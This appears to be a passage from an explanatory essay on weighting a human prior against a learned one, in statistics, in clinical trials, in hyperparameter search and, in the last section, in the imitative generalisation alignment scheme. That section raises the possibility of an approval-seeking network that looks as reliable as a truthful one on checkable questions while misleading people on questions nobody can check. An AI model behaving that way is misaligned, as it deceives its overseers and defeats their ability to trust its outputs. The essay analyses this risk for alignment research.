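If the check finds a conflict, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends switching to a weaker prior unless the data are certainly sufficient to overwhelm the original one. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) suggests preparing a series of weaker priors before seeing the data, then moving through the series until the conflict disappears. This leaves the analyst less freedom to pick a prior for the answer it gives.

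### Letting the data weight two priors

Instead of choosing one prior, the analyst can use a weighted average of both. Suppose the learned prior is N(2, 1), and the analyst gives it the same weight as the clinician's:

p(θ) = 0.5 × N(0, 1) + 0.5 × N(2, 1).

Under each prior, the predicted measurement has a variance of 2, so the probability density of a result of 3 is proportional to exp(−3²/4) under the clinician's prior and exp(−1²/4) under the learned one. The density is e², or about 7.4, times as high under the learned prior, so Bayes' rule raises that prior's weight from 0.5 to 7.4/8.4, or 0.88. The posterior mean is 1.5 under the clinician's prior and 2.5 under the learned one, and their weighted average is now 2.4.

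The mixture also protects against choosing the worse prior. It always gives the data at least half the probability that the better prior gave them, so its total log score is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below that prior's. This limit holds no matter how many results arrive, and the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand which prior is better.

### Robust mixtures and power priors in clinical trials

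Medical statisticians protect a trial against a misleading prior by using a robust mixture prior, which combines an informative part, usually based on past trials, with a vague part. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) interprets the weight on the informative part as the probability that the old and new treatment effects are related in the way that part assumes.

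Suppose the analyst gives Beta(4, 9) a weight of 0.8 and a flat prior 0.2. The results then depend on how well the trial agrees with Beta(4, 9):

| Successes in 20 patients | New weight on Beta(4, 9) | Posterior mean, Beta(4, 9) alone | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, flat prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

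*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) also gives the vague part a weight of 0.2, which corresponds to a 20% chance of conflict. In its worked example, six findings in the current control group slightly raised the weight of the historical prior, and seven began to lower it.

The vague part of the mixture must not be too wide, or the clinician's prior can gain weight from a result that conflicts with it. Suppose the analyst mixes the clinician's N(0, 1) equally with a normal distribution that has the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. A measurement of 3 lowers the weight on the clinician's prior from 0.5 to 0.44. If the standard deviation is 100, the same measurement raises that weight to 0.88, because such a wide prior gives very little probability to any particular result.

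With a power prior, the analyst has to choose *a*, the fraction at which each past patient counts. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a version, the normalised power prior, that treats *a* as unknown and gives it its own prior, so that the data can revise it. However, *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that the posterior for *a* converges to zero if there is any discrepancy between the past and current data. With enough patients, the method would discard a past trial over a difference too small to matter clinically. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which large datasets led to more discounting than desired.

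Other methods use the new data to set the mixture's starting weight, but someone still has to choose a number. One, included in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), adds just enough of the vague prior to remove the conflict at a threshold of 0.05. *WOW* (2025) describes a method in which the user must specify how large a difference would be clinically meaningful. It also warns that adaptive weights can still rely too heavily on past data when there is a conflict.

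### Fading an expert's prior during a search

Engineers who tune neural networks get new results after every trial, so they can start with an expert's prior and reduce its influence as they learn more. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, ask the expert for a probability, π(x), that each combination of settings x is the best one. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tests the combination with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. πBO first multiplies that expected improvement by

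π(x)^(β/n),

where n is the number of the trial and β reflects trust in the expert. For a search of 100 trials, Hvarfner and colleagues set β to 10. If the expert considers one combination 100 times as likely as another to be the best, it has a 100-fold advantage at trial 10, a 2.5-fold advantage at trial 50 and a 1.6-fold advantage at trial 100.

A good prior can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. On one image-classification task, with a prior centred on published default settings, πBO did better after four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. Hvarfner and colleagues also tried a deliberately wrong prior, concentrated in the worst region of three test problems. Within 100 trials, πBO had roughly caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This comparison slightly favours πBO, because the ordinary search also began by testing the bad prior's peak.

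"πBO: Augmenting Acquisition Functions with User Beliefs for Bayesian Optimization" proves that a bad prior cannot hurt in the long run, but the guarantee is weak early on. At trial n, it allows πBO's worst-case loss to be up to (max π / min π)^(β/n) times the ordinary method's, where π is the expert's prior and β sets how strongly the prior is weighted. If the expert's highest and lowest probabilities differ by a factor of a million and β is 10, this multiplier is still 1,000 at trial 20 of a 100-trial search.

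πBO fades the prior on a fixed schedule, whether or not the results support it. Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023), in *PriorBand*, made the fading depend on the results. Their program draws new combinations from the expert's prior, from the neighbourhood of the best combination so far, or at random. It calculates how probable the most successful combinations are under the prior and under the neighbourhood distribution, and draws more often from the one that fits them better. For a bad prior, the team used the worst of 50,000 random combinations. PriorBand still matched the same method without a prior, on a budget of about 12 full training runs.

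Later methods test or limit human priors. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let experts supply new priors during the search. The program rejects a prior if the settings it favours look much less promising than those near the best result so far. Deliberately misleading priors made results worse, and rejection helped substantially on every task except one, where the test often failed to detect them. In longer searches of 500 trials, programs using Gaussian processes recovered even without rejection, but those using random forests, another kind of statistical model, did not. The test also rejected some good priors. Fehring and colleagues suggest treating a rejection as a warning that the user can overrule.

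*HapBO* limits the prior's influence instead of phasing it out, so the prior can never reduce a combination's score by more than a factor of ten. When its developers gave several methods a description that pointed to the worst settings, HapBO performed worse at first but then recovered better than all but one of the others. They acknowledge that a misleading prior can still make HapBO perform worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when there are few trials.

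Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, claim to prove a stronger guarantee, that a misleading prior cannot make their method perform worse than it would without a prior. The method stops early if the prior and the results together are convincing enough, and otherwise uses its full budget. The proof assumes that forecasts of a network's final performance, made from partial training, become accurate as results accumulate.

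The bad priors in all these tests were artificial. Real experts probably make less extreme mistakes, such as favouring settings that are good but not the best, and these may be harder to detect.

### When the data cannot decide

These methods work only if the results can distinguish between the priors. Suppose a trial enrols only patients under 65, and the clinician's prior and the learned prior make identical predictions for them. For patients over 80, the clinician expects a success rate 10 percentage points lower, while the learned prior predicts no difference. If the priors start with equal weights, their weights will stay equal however many patients the trial enrols. The mixture predicts a rate five points lower for patients over 80, but only because the analyst started with equal weights. The same problem arises with the husky photographs, because photographs taken on snow can't show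 which prior is right about grass.

Reducing the weight of the clinician's prior on a fixed schedule would be worse, because the learned prior would outweigh it after enough results from younger patients, even though none of those results contradicted the clinician's. A fixed schedule is less risky in hyperparameter search, because the program can test any combination of settings.

A small advantage on familiar cases can also determine which prior the mixture relies on for unfamiliar ones. If the learned prior gives each of 1,000 younger patients' results a probability 1% higher than the human prior does, the data favour it by about 21,000 to 1. The mixture would then rely on it almost entirely for patients over 80 as well.

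The analyst can avoid this by splitting the prior. The learned prior could supply the success rate for younger patients, where data can correct it, and the clinician could supply the difference between the age groups. But the analyst still has to judge that the clinician knows more about that difference, and the trial can't show whether that judgement is right.

### Can the judge always adopt the network's prior?

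In imitative generalisation, the amplified judge decides between the human prior and the learned one. Barnes argued, in response to Ngo's doubts about human priors, that nobody has a way to get a better prior than an amplified judge's best one. If such judges think the network's prior is better than their own, they "can always just use this prior". She wrote that this makes the scheme strictly better, in theory, than the alternative.

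Letting a judge choose between their own prior and the network's can't hurt if the judge always picks the better one, but it can if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the network's prior is better on 60% of topics and the judge's is better on 40%, always by the same margin. Compared with always using the network's prior, a judge who picks correctly with probability q gains on 0.4q of the topics and loses on 0.6(1 − q). The choice helps only if q is above 0.6. This threshold rises as networks improve. If the network's prior is better on 90% of topics, the judge has to be right more than 90% of the time.

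People don't always choose the better option. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most participants preferred their own forecasts to a statistical model's, even though the model's were better. Those participants had no AI assistance, which might have helped them choose.

The judge must also be able to adopt the network's prior without understanding it, which in practice means copying the network's predictions. This can be reasonable. Clinicians who couldn't explain the chemistry of a blood test still trust it because it has a good record. The judge can come to trust a network in the same way on questions whose answers soon become known, such as next month's sales.

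Barnes's supporters can add that someone always makes this choice. Developers who train a network in the ordinary way adopt its prior, usually without asking whether a better one is available. Imitative generalisation at least lets the judge reject that prior on some topics but not others.

However, the choice matters most on questions whose answers nobody can check, and both a truthful network and an approval-seeking one could have a good record on the questions people can check. A judge who adopts the network's prior without examining it therefore brings back the safety problem that Christiano designed the scheme to solve. AI assistants may not help, because they have implicit priors of their own and may share the network's faults. Barnes herself wrote that it is unclear what kind of annotations would let a person understand a network well enough to judge how plausible it is.

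A judge who can't tell which prior is better has to consider the stakes. Suppose adopting the network's prior would bring a gain of 1 on 90% of topics and a loss of L on the rest. Adopting it everywhere is beneficial on average only if L is below 9. When the task is labelling dogs, a mistake probably does about as much harm as a correct answer does good, so the judge should adopt it. When the task is deciding whether an AI system's plan is safe to carry out, one mistake could outweigh any number of small gains, and the judge would need to examine the network's prior before relying on it.
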